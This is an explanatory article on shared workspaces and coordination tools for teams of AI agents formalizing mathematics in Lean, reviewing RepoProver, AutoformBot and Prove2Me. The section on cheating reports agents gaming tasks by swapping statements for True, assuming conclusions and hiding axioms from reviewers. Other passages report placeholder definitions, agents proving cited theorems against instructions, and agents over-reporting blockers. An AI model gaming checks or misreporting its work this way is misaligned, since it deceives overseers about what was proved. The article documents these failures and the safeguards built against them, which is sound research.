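# Shared workspaces and coordination tools for AI agents on large formal projects

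## Lean, proof dependencies and what a team of agents has to share

A shared workspace is any store that several agents read and write to coordinate, such as a code repository, a task list or a graph of theorem statements. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools such as a shell, a text editor and a proof checker. Its harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the instructions, some memory and a way to start further agents. In 2026, teams of agents began to write formal proofs and programs too long for any one agent to keep track of. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project, in which about 30,000 agent runs turned a 500-page graduate combinatorics textbook into 130,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics within a week.

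Work on that scale raises the engineering question of how far the agents depend on tools that divide the work and keep its parts consistent. Formal mathematics is a convenient place to study this because a small program can check whether each proof is valid. The program checks little else, and the coordination tools exist largely to handle the rest.

### What the kernel checks

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. An author writes a statement, such as a + b = b + a for all natural numbers, and then a proof, usually as a list of tactics. Tactics are commands, such as "argue by induction on b", that run programs to build a proof term, which is a complete derivation in Lean's core logic. Lean treats the statement as a type and the proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that it has the right type. The kernel does this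 check, and The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, describes it as a minimal program that does nothing else. A faulty tactic or a language model that guesses may fail to find a proof, but the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces.

The kernel itself can have bugs. On 28 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program get a proof of False accepted, and with it any theorem, according to the manual's release note for *Lean 4.32.2*. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, though it had recently had a different one. Nobody hits a flaw like this by accident in ordinary work, but it is a reason to run more than one checker on an important result.

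A Lean user can write the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean then accepts the statement provisionally and other proofs can use it, so a team can settle its plan before it proves anything. However, Lean turns `sorry` into an axiom, and a theorem whose own proof is complete inherits that axiom from any unfinished result it relies on. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, points out that the editor marks a theorem as finished even when a lemma it depends on still contains `sorry`. A team can check for this with a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For finished work, the command should list at most the three standard axioms.

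The same chapter advises checking unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same way as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends the tool comparator, which rebuilds the proof in a sandbox and checks that the theorem proved is identical to one in a trusted file.

### Proved, and still the wrong theorem

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot check faithfulness, which is whether the statement matches what the mathematician meant, because that meaning is expressed in ordinary language. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a theorem about a natural number n assumes both n < 3 and 5 < n. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows and the kernel accepts the proof.

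Lean's conventions produce less obvious failures. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the integral of a function that is not integrable, as *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) warns in its rules for comparing statements. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean. For example, the identity n − m + m = n fails for natural numbers n = 0 and m = 1, because Lean computes the left side as 1. Language models also make cruder errors. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists conditions that a model replaced with the hypothesis True, claims that something exists with no constraint on what it is, and definitions left as sorry. Every theorem about an object defined that way compiles but has no content.

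Review by another model does not reliably catch these. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports on a formula from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. The checkers translated the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics and judged it faithful. Only a later look at the proof showed that two of the hypotheses, on the completeness and the ordering of the zeros, contradicted each other.

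Che and colleagues quote a test on 227 graduate-level statements in which an agent running GPT-5.2 wrote Lean that compiled for 87.2% of them and was faithful for 57.7%. Current models are well ahead of GPT-5.2 and probably do better, but the compiler's output would not have revealed this gap of about thirty points. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) measured how well different methods detect unfaithful statements, using a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements with known distortions. Type-checking caught 41.2% of the distorted statements and a language-model judge caught 63.3%. Their own method, which tests what a statement implies and what implies it, caught 89.6% with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. Even on their own benchmark, it missed about one distorted statement in ten.

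### Dependency graphs and blueprints

A large proof splits into definitions and lemmas that rely on one another. A dependency graph has a node for each definition or lemma and an arrow wherever one uses another. It can't contain cycles, because a cycle would be circular reasoning. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a + b = b + a, whose proof uses two lemmas, 0 + a = a and (a + 1) + b = (a + b) + 1. A contributor can finish the main proof while the second lemma is still marked `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and somebody else can prove that lemma without looking at the main proof.

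Che and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependency. A statement dependency is something the theorem's statement mentions, here the definitions of natural number and addition, while a proof dependency occurs only in the proof. If a change to a proof dependency breaks the proof, the kernel reports it, but a change to a statement dependency can change what the theorem means while every check still passes. In their example, a colleague or an agent swaps the order of two operations in the body of clamp, a function that moves a number into the interval from lo to hi. The old and new versions differ only when lo is larger than hi. With lo = 5, hi = 0 and the number 7, for instance, the result changes from 5 to 0. All proofs still compile and a line-by-line comparison shows one edited line, but five theorems now concern a different function, and two of them never mention clamp by name.

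Human teams manage such graphs with blueprints. A blueprint is a readable plan of a formalization, with definitions, lemmas and proofs in ordinary mathematics, links to the Lean code, and a coloured dependency graph that shows what the team has stated and what it has proved. The usual software is leanblueprint, which the mathematician Patrick Massot released in 2020. Contributors submit changes to the code as pull requests, proposed edits that a reviewer reads before they enter the shared repository. Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, had about 2.2 million lines by early 2026. It relies on human reviewers and on a merge queue, a program that tests approved changes in batches and, if a batch fails, splits it to find the change that caused the failure.

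This works, but it is slow. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) notes that the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a community formalization of a theorem by Peter Scholze, took roughly eighteen months and ended in July 2022. Imperial College London's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem has funding for five years, and its leader, Kevin Buzzard, has said he "cannot formalize it alone".

Zhu and colleagues think the standard blueprint is badly designed because it keeps the plan in a LaTeX document and the proofs in Lean. Contributors have to record in the LaTeX, by hand, which lemmas use which and which are done, and the plan stops matching the code. Zhu and colleagues wrote a tool that extracts this information from the Lean code, ran it on five existing projects, including Imperial's, and found errors in the handwritten plans. In a formalization of Carleson's theorem, the plan contained a lemma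 that nothing used, because the code relied on a related one. In a project on Brownian motion, a missing arrow made a lemma look unused when it was not. The paper shows that such mismatches occur, but it does not count them or measure the time lost to them, so how much they matter is still unknown.

A project on the prime number theorem adopted the tool in January 2026. Terence Tao, who helps run the project, noticed in the automatic graph that an AI-written proof of one lemma used none of the lemmas around it. The lemma was misstated and had been too easy to prove. A graph maintained by hand would have shown the dependencies people expected instead of the ones the proof used.

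A blueprint also gives agents a supply of small tasks. In a trial on a multivariate version of Taylor's theorem, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 Pro draft the plan and a prover named Aristotle fill in the gaps. After one revision of the plan, Aristotle had proved all but three nodes. Those three had failed because the plan used the wrong notion of derivative at the ends of an interval, and a person corrected them. Asking the model to refine the plan had not reliably fixed such errors, because the prover returned little more than a list of unsolved nodes. The graph narrowed down where the problem was, but a person had to work out the cause. More recent tools such as *Numina Fuse* (2026) put the blueprint, the graph and statement review on one page that people and agents both use.

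### A proof-only edit in a chain of four files

Dependencies also add computing time. Suppose there are four Lean files, and each imports the one before it. File A proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. File B uses this to show that any finite sum of even numbers is even. File C applies B to 2 + 4 + … + 2n, and file D concludes that n(n + 1), which equals that sum, is even. If an agent then shortens the proof in A without changing the statement, nothing in B, C or D can break. In ordinary Lean files, the build system still recompiles all four in order, because each file must be compiled before the next. If each file takes five minutes, the rebuild takes twenty.

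Stoll (2022) raised this puzzle on the Lean community's forum. Recompiling after a new lemma makes sense, because Lean's automation searches all the lemmas in scope and may behave differently with one more. A new proof of an existing lemma has no such effect. Lean's developers have since addressed this with modules, which are files that opt in to separating public from private content. Proofs are always private, and according to *Source Files and Modules* in The Lean Language Reference, a change to private content triggers no rebuilds elsewhere. Mathlib switched to modules in November 2025 (Morrison 2025, *Mathlib has moved to the new module system*), but projects built on top of it, such as Imperial's, had not yet opted in. Chen and colleagues' claim that Lean recompiles everything downstream even after a proof-only edit is therefore true of ordinary files but not of modules.

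Another remedy is to store statements and proofs in separate files. Each of the four lemmas gets a statement file, which ends in `sorry`, and a proof file. The proof file for B imports A's statement file but not A's proof file. The table lists what Lean has to compile after three kinds of edit.

| Edit | Ordinary files | Modules with public imports, as in Mathlib | Separate statement and proof files |
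|---|---|---|---|
| New proof of A, same statement | A, B, C, D | A | A's proof |
| New public lemma added next to A | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | the new lemma's own files |
| Changed statement of A | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A's statement, A's proof, B's proof |

Because of this separation, Lean alone will always report B as incomplete, since B's proof depends on a statement that ends in `sorry`. Another program has to record that A has an accepted proof of exactly that statement. It must also rule out circular dependencies, because a proof of A from B and a proof of B from A would each compile. Chen and colleagues built their platform, Prove2Me, on this arrangement.

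How disruptive the rebuilds are depends on the hardware and on how many agents build at once. Ullrich (2026), in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*, reports that a large server compiles all of Mathlib, over 9,000 files, in nine and a half minutes. That is manageable for one person, but much harder to manage when hundreds of agents each rebuild their own branch whenever the shared branch changes.

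### Why agents need memory outside the model

A project of 130,000 lines does not fit comfortably in a language model's context window, the text it can process at one time, and a new agent run starts with only what earlier runs wrote down. In Gloeckle and colleagues' initial design, one agent wrote all the definitions and statements, then launched and supervised a prover for each theorem. This worked for simple preprints and single book chapters but did not scale further, which they attributed to "its limited context handling". They then moved the project's state into files under version control.

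Agents on separate branches also cannot see one another's unfinished work. In the textbook project, three chapters each needed a data type for a kind of partition, and the agents defined it three times. The versions were mathematically equivalent, but one already had 8,000 lines of supporting code, and the agents chose to prove it equivalent to the shared version rather than replace it. The kernel accepts such duplicates because two definitions with different names are both legal. Elsewhere in the book, two definitions of one map disagreed, and both were wrong. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem with lemmas, where agents formalize one lemma in incompatible ways, neither version can replace the other, and one agent's work is lost.

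A team of agents therefore has to share at least the exact wording of its definitions and statements, and an up-to-date record of what is proved and what someone is already working on. A note of what failed, and why, keeps other agents from trying it again. People need most of this too, but they can remember earlier work and ask a colleague.

### Measures of quality

Whether the proof compiles is only a small part of what a reader might want to know about a million lines of agent-written code. Seven measures are worth keeping separate.

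| Measure | Meaning | Does a checker enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Every proof establishes its formal statement, with no sorry and no unusual axioms | Yes: the kernel, plus a check of the axioms |
| Faithfulness | The formal statements and definitions mean what the source means | No; tools can supply evidence |
| Generality | Results hold as broadly as later users will need, say for all commutative rings and not just the integers | No |
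| Duplication | How often the code defines or proves the same thing again | No; searches find some cases |
| Readability | A person can follow the names, the structure and the arguments | Only surface conventions, through style checkers |
| Ease of upkeep | The effort of changing a part, or of keeping the whole working as Lean and Mathlib change | No; a build shows only that the code compiles today |
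| Cost | Money, computing, elapsed time and human hours | No |

For software in ordinary programming languages even the top row weakens, because tests sample a program's behaviour and prove nothing about the rest.

A program can help keep a formal statement faithful by preventing changes to it once a person has approved it. Comparator does this for a final theorem, and Che and colleagues' tool does it during development, blocking any edit that alters a locked statement or definition. In 344 test runs with an AI agent, no change to a locked statement got through. Someone still has to read a statement before approving it, so the number of statements that need reading matters a great deal in a project with thousands of lemmas.

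## RepoProver: thirty thousand agent runs in one repository

Gloeckle and colleagues, based mainly at Meta, wrote RepoProver for their project on Darij Grinberg's textbook *An Introduction to Algebraic Combinatorics*. The software coordinates agents with tools that human programmers use: a repository under version control, a folder of to-do notes, code review and a merge queue. The group chose the book because its proofs are complete and start from mathematics already in Mathlib, while most of its results are missing from Mathlib. The agents therefore had little to copy, and they had no internet access.

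A language model picked 340 definitions and theorems as targets and left out lemmas that only serve a larger proof. After a week, the repository held about 5,900 declarations (Lean's word for named definitions and theorems), including a completed version of every target. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 Opus, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

### The life of one task

The documentation for the *RepoProver* code (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a project starts. A person splits the book's source into chapters and writes a file listing each chapter's targets. A target could be a theorem such as the Cauchy–Binet formula, which gives the determinant of a product of two rectangular matrices. The coordinator, an ordinary Python program, reads the list and launches agents.

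A sketcher agent receives the whole chapter and writes Lean versions of its definitions and statements, with `sorry` in place of every proof. The coordinator then gives the formula to a prover agent. By default, only one agent works on a target at a time. The prover has its own branch, a separate line of changes in the version-control program git, and can write only to that branch. It can run pieces of Lean code, search Mathlib and use a short list of shell commands.

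The prover may discover that the statement is wrong or that a helper lemma is missing. It can fix the problem itself or write an issue, a short text file in a folder of the same repository. A maintainer agent later works on the issue. Each prover edits one Lean file, while a maintainer can change many (14 in the largest case). The group added issues and maintainers during the project because provers working only from a list of theorems had no good way to report what was blocking them.

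When the proof compiles, the prover submits it as a pull request. One reviewer agent compares any new statements with the book, and another looks at naming, documentation and design. Each can approve the change, ask for revisions or reject it. Rejection is for hopeless cases, such as a flawed proof strategy or a duplicate of an existing result, and a single rejection ends the pull request. If a reviewer asks for revisions, the pull request goes back to the prover with an explanation, for up to ten rounds.

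After a change receives two approvals, it enters RepoProver's merge queue, which takes changes one at a time, merges each with the current main branch and builds the result. The build catches errors that git misses. For example, if one agent renames a lemma while another, working in a different file, writes a proof that uses the old name, git reports no conflict and each branch compiles by itself, but the combination does not. If the merge or the build fails, the change goes back to its agent, which has to update its branch, repair the proof and queue again.

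| Role | Job | Runs | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketcher | Writes a chapter's definitions and statements | 85 | under 0.1% |
| Prover | Proves one assigned theorem | 8,704 | 30% |
| Maintainer | Works on one issue | 6,467 | 54% |
| Mathematical reviewer | Compares changes with the book | 6,797 | 5% |
| Engineering reviewer | Checks the quality of the code | 6,805 | 2% |
| Triage | Closes issues that other agents have solved | 550 | 3% |
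| Scan | Looks for duplication and other global problems | 307 | 5% |
| Progress | Tracks the targets | 331 | 1% |

Reviewers made up nearly half of all runs but used about 6% of the tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The logs lack detailed counts for the first hours, so the sketchers' recorded share is probably too low.

### Output, rejections and cost

The code grew steadily, by about 18,000 lines a day. A typical change was about 100 lines long, short enough for a reviewer to read in full. But most of the computing went into work that never reached the main branch, as Gloeckle and colleagues' breakdown of how the runs ended shows.

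| How the run ended | Runs | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Change merged | 3,490 | 20% |
| Change approved but never merged | 589 | 2% |
| Ten rounds of revision used up | 976 | 8% |
| Turn limit reached | 11 | 0.1% |
| No change submitted, task reported as blocked | 4,668 | 10% |
| No change submitted, other | 14,192 | 9% |
| Aborted by a restart or technical failure | 6,120 | 52% |

Reviewers submit no changes of their own, and their 13,600 runs probably make up most of the 14,192 in the second-to-last row. Among the other agents' runs, about one in five ended in a merge. More ended with the agent reporting that something else was blocking its work.

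The paper doesn't report the number of outright rejections. The closest figure is the 976 runs that used up their ten rounds, compared with 4,079 that were approved, or roughly one in five of these runs. This figure only partly reflects review, because merge conflicts and failed builds also send a change back.

The group estimates the cost at about $100,000, or $200 a page and $300 a target. The agents wrote 561 million tokens but read 83 billion, because a model rereads its whole conversation at every turn and the average run had 55 turns. At full price the bill would have been $430,000, which implies $5 per million tokens read. Providers charge about a tenth of that for text the model has recently processed, but the logs did not record how often the discount applied. If every run was of average length, about 3 billion of the tokens read were new text. At three times the base price, including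 a storage fee, the new text would cost about $45,000. Rereading would add $42,000 and output $14,000.

Gloeckle and colleagues conclude that the $100,000 cost matches or undercuts the salaries of a team of human experts. They give no figure for those salaries, so readers can't check the comparison, and the $100,000 excludes the eight machines and the group's own time. About half the tokens, though, went to aborted runs, many caused by faults the group fixed along the way. The group expects that repeating the method with the same models would cost three to ten times less.

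### How the merge queue held up the work

The team merged 3,490 changes in a week, an average of one every three minutes. The queue built one change at a time, so it couldn't merge faster than one change per build, however many agents were waiting. At busy times, approved changes waited so long that they no longer fitted the main branch, which had changed in the meantime. The agents had to update them and queue again, often more than once. Some gave up and filed an issue instead. Each new issue could start another maintainer, whose changes joined the same queue and added to the congestion.

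Gloeckle and colleagues blame the aborted runs on the queue, an overloaded network drive and time-outs while copying branches. They do not report waiting times or separate the three causes, so the size of the queue's effect is uncertain. The queue clearly slowed the project, but the network drive may have wasted more tokens.

The coordinator also had no record of which tasks depended on which. Agents often noted these dependencies in issues and code comments without being told to, but the software didn't use this information. It put blocked tasks back in the queue, where another agent would pick them up and get stuck for the same reason. The group proposes using a dependency graph of tasks to determine the order in which agents start.

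### Wrong definitions and work nobody needed

Early on, some agents wrote placeholder definitions. For example, they defined a complicated map as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The hardest case was the Bender–Knuth involution, which acts on tableaux, diagrams of boxes filled with numbers. After setting aside certain matched entries, it exchanges the roles of k and k + 1 in each row. Grinberg uses five pages, two worked examples and two drawings to define it.

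The agents defined this map in two conflicting ways, for two different theorems. One version ignored the matching rule and flipped every entry it was allowed to. The other applied the rule but chose entries from the wrong end of the row. Provers kept proving any lemma that happened to hold for a broken definition. When a lemma was false, they left comments, issues and even counterexamples, then moved on. The shared workspace contained the information needed to find the mistake, but no agent had the job of putting it together. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that their prompts made things worse by stressing progress on proofs, and that reviewers did too by insisting on protecting existing code.

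Agents also proved things the project did not need. The book cites Kasteleyn's formula, which counts the ways to tile a rectangle with dominoes, without proving it. Once an agent had stated the formula in Lean, its `sorry` looked like any other gap. Despite instructions not to prove cited theorems, agents began to develop the theory of Pfaffians, which are related to determinants, so that they could prove the formula.

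When the group required agents to document what blocked them, some became what the paper calls "LLM bureaucrats" and explained at length why a distant issue prevented any work. With looser rules, the agents took more initiative but duplicated code and mixed conventions. The group advises starting with loose rules and tightening them near the end. This is a rule of thumb from a single run that the group adjusted as it went, without comparing settings under controlled conditions.

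The scan and progress agents were supposed to catch problems that spanned chapters, but they did not look deeply enough. A few times the researchers stopped the run, had separate agents write a detailed report on the remaining targets and what was blocking each one, and restarted the system from that report. After one of these interventions cleared out stale issues, the share of successful runs rose. People did some of the project management in this way, though they contributed almost nothing to the mathematics.

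### Checks on the finished textbook

Gloeckle and colleagues spot-checked key statements and definitions by hand, but do not say how many. They relied on the reviewer agents for the rest and acknowledge that some statements may not match the book's meaning. To make further checking easier, they published a website that shows the book and the Lean code side by side.

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington have since done a broader check, reported in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*. They used a language model to judge whether the Lean version of each of 1,438 statements from the released code implies the book's version, and the reverse. The model judged 82% equivalent to the book, 1% stronger and 18% divergent. In a second method, one model translated the Lean back into English without seeing the book, and another compared the translation with the book. This method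 gave 19% divergent. The two methods agreed on 78% of statements.

These figures are uncertain because people checked only 20 of the judge's verdicts, all from the Washington group's own formalization of a different textbook. They agreed with all ten favourable verdicts and eight of the ten unfavourable ones. If the judge was equally reliable on Grinberg's book, about 14% of the statements diverge from it. The audit also covered many minor results, so the rate among the 340 targets could be lower. Still, the figures suggest that review by agents had not settled whether the statements matched the book. In the Washington group's own project, the confirmed errors included added hypotheses and a theorem about n × n matrices that the Lean code proves only for n from 1 to 7.

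Meek and colleagues found nothing wrong with the proofs themselves. Five uses of `sorry` remained, all in exercises, and there were no extra axioms. They also checked how often the Lean proof of a result uses the earlier results that the book's proof relies on, and found only 45% of those links by name. In 24 of the 30 missing links that they examined by hand, the agent had used a suitable Mathlib lemma directly rather than duplicating an earlier result. Only 4% of the proofs could be replaced by a single Mathlib theorem, so little of the week's work restated the library.

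The Lean project's site now hosts an *Algebraic Combinatorics Blueprint* built on the formalization. This is a small sign of reuse, though the blueprint uses the code as an example and not as a foundation for other mathematics.

### From one book to twenty-six

Two months later, much the same group released a successor called AutoformBot. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) used it with Claude Opus 4.6 on 26 open-access textbooks and lecture notes, from real analysis to algebraic geometry. The new design addresses several of RepoProver's problems.

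One agent, the orchestrator, plans the whole project and writes no Lean. It keeps a dependency graph of tasks, which RepoProver lacked. It gives each task at most one statement or one specific repair, and can revise the plan when a target turns out to be difficult. Worker agents do the formalizing, and several can attempt the same task in parallel. A supervisor reports on the quality of each target after a merge. When a task fails, another agent, the trace analyzer, reads the record of the attempt and writes a guide for the next worker, including the code that almost worked and the strategies that failed.

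The merge queue now tests changes in batches, as Mathlib's does. Suppose eight changes are waiting and the sixth is faulty. The queue builds all eight together, which fails, then the first four, which succeeds, then the first six, which fails, and then the first five, which succeeds. After these four builds, it can merge the first five changes and reject the sixth, but the last two need another test. If no change were faulty, one build would be enough. Rammal and colleagues do not report waiting times either, so they have not measured how much batching helped.

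The system ran for about a week on each book and produced about 484,000 lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines. It formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71%, and finished none of the books. Coverage ranged from 99% in real analysis, which Mathlib already treats at length, to 40% in a course on representations of Lie groups. The group stopped work on a book once each further success became very expensive.

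It is hard to tell whether the later project improved on RepoProver's quality, because the two counted success differently. The later project has three language-model judges score each target for faithfulness, mathematical correctness and code quality, and a target counts only if it passes all three. Its books were also harder on average. Rammal and colleagues themselves rate the code below what human experts write.

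Cost per result did not clearly fall. They report price-weighted tokens but no dollar total. Their 183 billion weighted tokens would come to about $900,000 at RepoProver's rate of $5 per million, or $320 for each formalized statement, against $300 for RepoProver. The cost varies widely by subject, and the same calculation gives $17 a statement for real analysis and about $3,100 for the Lie groups course. For Richard Stanley's *Topics in Algebraic Combinatorics*, the book closest in subject to Grinberg's, it gives $195. That is cheaper than RepoProver, but one short book with 39 targets is weak evidence that costs are falling.

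### What happened when the group removed a component

The only controlled comparisons in the two projects also used Stanley's book. With three workers per task and a budget of 600 million weighted tokens, the full system completed 77% of the targets. It completed 64% without the orchestrator's re-planning, 57% without the trace analyzer and 51% without the supervisor. The version with a fixed plan was more efficient up to about 100 million tokens but then got stuck on the difficult targets, so re-planning seems to have helped only after the easy theorems were proved.

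With 39 targets, the difference between 64% and 77% is five theorems, which could be luck. The trace analyzer result suggests that a written record of failures keeps a team from repeating them, and workers without the analyzer used up their budget fastest. Changing the model made a bigger difference than removing any of these parts. With one worker per task and 1,200 million tokens, Claude completed 92% of the targets and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 46%. Extra workers mostly saved time. After four hours, three or five workers per task had completed 62–68% of the targets, while a single worker had completed 44%.

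None of these experiments removed the shared repository, the reviewers or the merge queue, so they can't show whether a team needs those tools. They show only that some additions to them probably helped.

### Cheating, and the one book that people reviewed

AutoformBot's workers often satisfied the wording of a task without doing the mathematics. Some kept a theorem's name but replaced its statement with True. Others wrote the theorem as a definition, which Lean accepts without proof, or put the desired conclusion among the assumptions. A worker might prove only that two vector spaces have the same dimension when the book constructs an isomorphism between them. Oversimplified definitions of basic objects such as manifolds were the most damaging, because many theorems rely on them.

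The group told reviewers to read the book itself and ignore the workers' explanations. They also wrote a program that searches the dependency graph for suspicious patterns, such as a proof that only returns one of its hypotheses. Stricter review reduced the problem, but workers then hid axioms in subtler ways, which reviewers also had to catch.

People with Lean expertise reviewed one of the 26 formalizations, again Stanley's, and Rammal and colleagues print their feedback unedited. The reviewers approved most of the results and noted that the code corrects a theorem of Kronecker's, which is false as Stanley states it. They also found two added axioms, each standing in for an unproved statement, and marked the two results that rely on them "Not ok". One lemma assumes an equation it should have proved. The reviewers concluded that most of the formalization is solid, but "the hardest statements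 are not formalized faithfully".

Rammal and colleagues take this as support for their automatic judges, which had passed 37 of the 39 targets. The support is limited, because the book is short and the system did unusually well on its subject. The paper reports no comparable review for the other 25 books. If faults are concentrated in the hardest statements, the courses on algebraic geometry and Lie groups need a human reader more than Stanley's book did.

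### Separate books

AutoformBot treated each book as a separate project with its own repository. Two books that need the same object can define it differently, as RepoProver's chapters did with partitions, and the books have no shared branch that would expose the conflict. Rammal and colleagues say that people still have to choose the order of the books and reconcile their conventions. The next steps listed in slides from Meta (June 2026) were to turn the code into reusable infrastructure in the style of Mathlib and to work with Lean experts on faithfulness. Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti*, a library that AI agents write following plans reviewed by people, is intended to be a single coherent collection from the start.

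Newer models can do more without a team. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, with one agent working alone on each theorem and a limit of $200. GPT-6 Astra proved 281, each within a single context window. However, people had written and checked the statements beforehand, and each theorem had its own workspace, so agents did not have to agree on definitions or merge their work. Arnal and colleagues propose testing next whether agents can recognize the theory that several results need and build it once.

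## Prove2Me: a shared graph of theorem statements

Chen and colleagues built Prove2Me, a website where agents share a graph of theorem statements and anyone with a coding agent can contribute. It has no main branch, unlike RepoProver, where every finished proof had to wait its turn to merge into a single one. A user tells the agent to fetch a setup page, and the agent then registers, reads the documentation and looks for unproved theorems. The user doesn't need to know Lean, or even the mathematics, and pays for the agent through an ordinary subscription.

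### Cards, proofs and disproofs

Prove2Me's unit of work is the card, which holds one theorem statement and, once the server has accepted a proof, that proof. An agent submits the statement in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proof, along with the imports it needs and a description in ordinary language. If the statement compiles, the server publishes it, and nobody can edit it after that. Each card belongs to one fixed version of Lean and Mathlib, and the platform keeps the versions separate. A project that moves to a newer Mathlib would presumably have to post its cards again.

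To prove a card, an agent uploads a Lean file with a theorem named `solution`. The server compiles the file and checks that the type of `solution` is exactly the card's statement and that the file contains no `sorry` or new axioms. A card can have several proofs from different agents. These all have the same type, so which one came first doesn't affect the rest of the graph.

An agent can also submit a disproof, a proof of the statement's negation. The server checks it and marks the card as false for everyone, whereas RepoProver's agents could only leave counterexamples in comments and issues.

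Agents can build on cards that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call a proof that imports other cards a proof-sketch. The file is complete, but it proves its target only if the imported statements hold. Each unproved import is a separate task that another agent can pick up.

### The Sensitivity Conjecture as a proof-sketch

Chen and colleagues use the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019, as their running example. Its core is a theorem about the n-dimensional hypercube, a graph whose vertices are the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, with an edge between any two strings that differ in exactly one bit. The strings with an even number of ones make up half of the vertices and have no edges among them. Huang showed that in any set of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 vertices, one more than half, at least one vertex has √n or more neighbours in the set. On the ordinary cube, where n = 3 and √3 is about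 1.7, any five of the eight corners must include one with at least two neighbours among the five.

The proof uses a matrix Aₙ with one row and one column for each vertex. A₁ is the 2 × 2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Each later Aₙ has Aₙ₋₁ in the top left corner, −Aₙ₋₁ in the bottom right, and an identity matrix in each of the other two corners. Its entries are 1 or −1 where two vertices are adjacent and 0 everywhere else. Three lemmas then give the theorem.

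The first gives the eigenvalues of Aₙ. Multiplying out the four blocks shows that Aₙ² is n times the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue is √n or −√n. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ of each.

The second is Cauchy's interlace theorem. If deleting some rows and the matching columns of a symmetric N × N matrix leaves an m × m matrix, then the i-th largest eigenvalue of the small matrix is at most the i-th largest of the big one, and at least the big one's eigenvalue in position i + N − m. Here N is 2ⁿ, and the small matrix keeps the m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 chosen vertices. For i = 1, the position is 1 + 2ⁿ − (2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1) = 2ⁿ⁻¹, which holds the last of the eigenvalues equal to √n. The largest eigenvalue of the small matrix is therefore at least √n. With one vertex fewer, the lower bound would be the next eigenvalue, −√n, which is useless.

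The third lemma bounds that eigenvalue above by the largest number of neighbours any vertex has. At the vertex where an eigenvector's entry is largest in absolute value, the eigenvalue times that entry is a sum of the entries at neighbouring vertices, some with a minus sign. None of these is larger in absolute value, so the eigenvalue cannot exceed that vertex's number of neighbours. Some vertex must therefore have at least √n neighbours.

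The sketch on Prove2Me imports these three statements, a small fourth lemma about the entries of the matrix, and a definition of the hypercube, and derives the theorem from them in a file without `sorry`. Unlike the paper's version, the formal theorem covers every set of more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ vertices, and it avoids the square root by stating that n is at most the square of the number of neighbours. Both differences are harmless, but a reader has to compare the two versions to know that.

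An agent can now prove Cauchy's theorem without downloading or compiling anything about hypercubes. Once all four lemmas have accepted proofs, the server marks the main theorem as proved.

The example demonstrates the method on a result that Barton, Commelin and colleagues had already formalized in Lean in *Huang's sensitivity theorem*. Aaronson's *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved* reports a simplification of the proof, by Shalev Ben-David, that avoids Cauchy's theorem. An agent could post that argument as a second sketch for the same card, and the theorem would be proved once either sketch had all its imports proved.

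The conjecture's name comes from a question about Boolean functions, which take n bits and return one. A function's sensitivity is the largest number of bits in any one input that would each change the output if flipped alone. Huang's theorem applies to these functions through a result of Gotsman and Linial. *Sensitivity conjecture (Problem 14.16) solved* explains that a function's sensitivity is therefore at least the square root of its degree, meaning the degree of the polynomial that represents it.

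In the Prove2Me project on this conjecture, one agent posted a sketch that imported a card named `gotsman_linial`, and a second agent disproved the card's statement. The sketch still correctly derived its target from that statement, but nobody could complete it because the statement was false. The first agent then posted `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which added a missing boundary condition and completed that branch of the proof.

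### Why separate checks add up

Prove2Me depends on a parent theorem being proved once every statement its sketch imports is proved, a property that Chen and colleagues state for Huang's theorem. This holds only if those statements don't change. Suppose somebody could edit the card for Cauchy's theorem after the server had accepted the sketch, so that the card no longer covered the largest eigenvalue. An agent could then prove the weaker card, and the server would mark Huang's theorem as proved even though its sketch needs the missing case. To prevent this, the server would have to recompile every sketch that used the card after each edit, but because cards never change, it needs to check each sketch only once.

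Permanence also prevents the silent changes of meaning that Che and colleagues illustrated with their clamp function, but it makes mistakes awkward to correct. An agent working in a repository can fix a wrong statement in place and repair whatever breaks, while on Prove2Me it has to post a new card and then a new version of every sketch that imported the old one. A wrong definition takes even more work to correct, because every card that mentions it has to be replaced.

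The graph must also have no cycles. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) proves a matching property for another system, CoCo-Prover. The proof orders the theorems so that each comes after the ones it uses. The first theorem needs nothing outside Lean and its libraries, so its proof is complete. Each later theorem uses only theorems whose proofs are already complete, so its proof is complete too. If two lemmas use each other, no such order exists, and both could be false.

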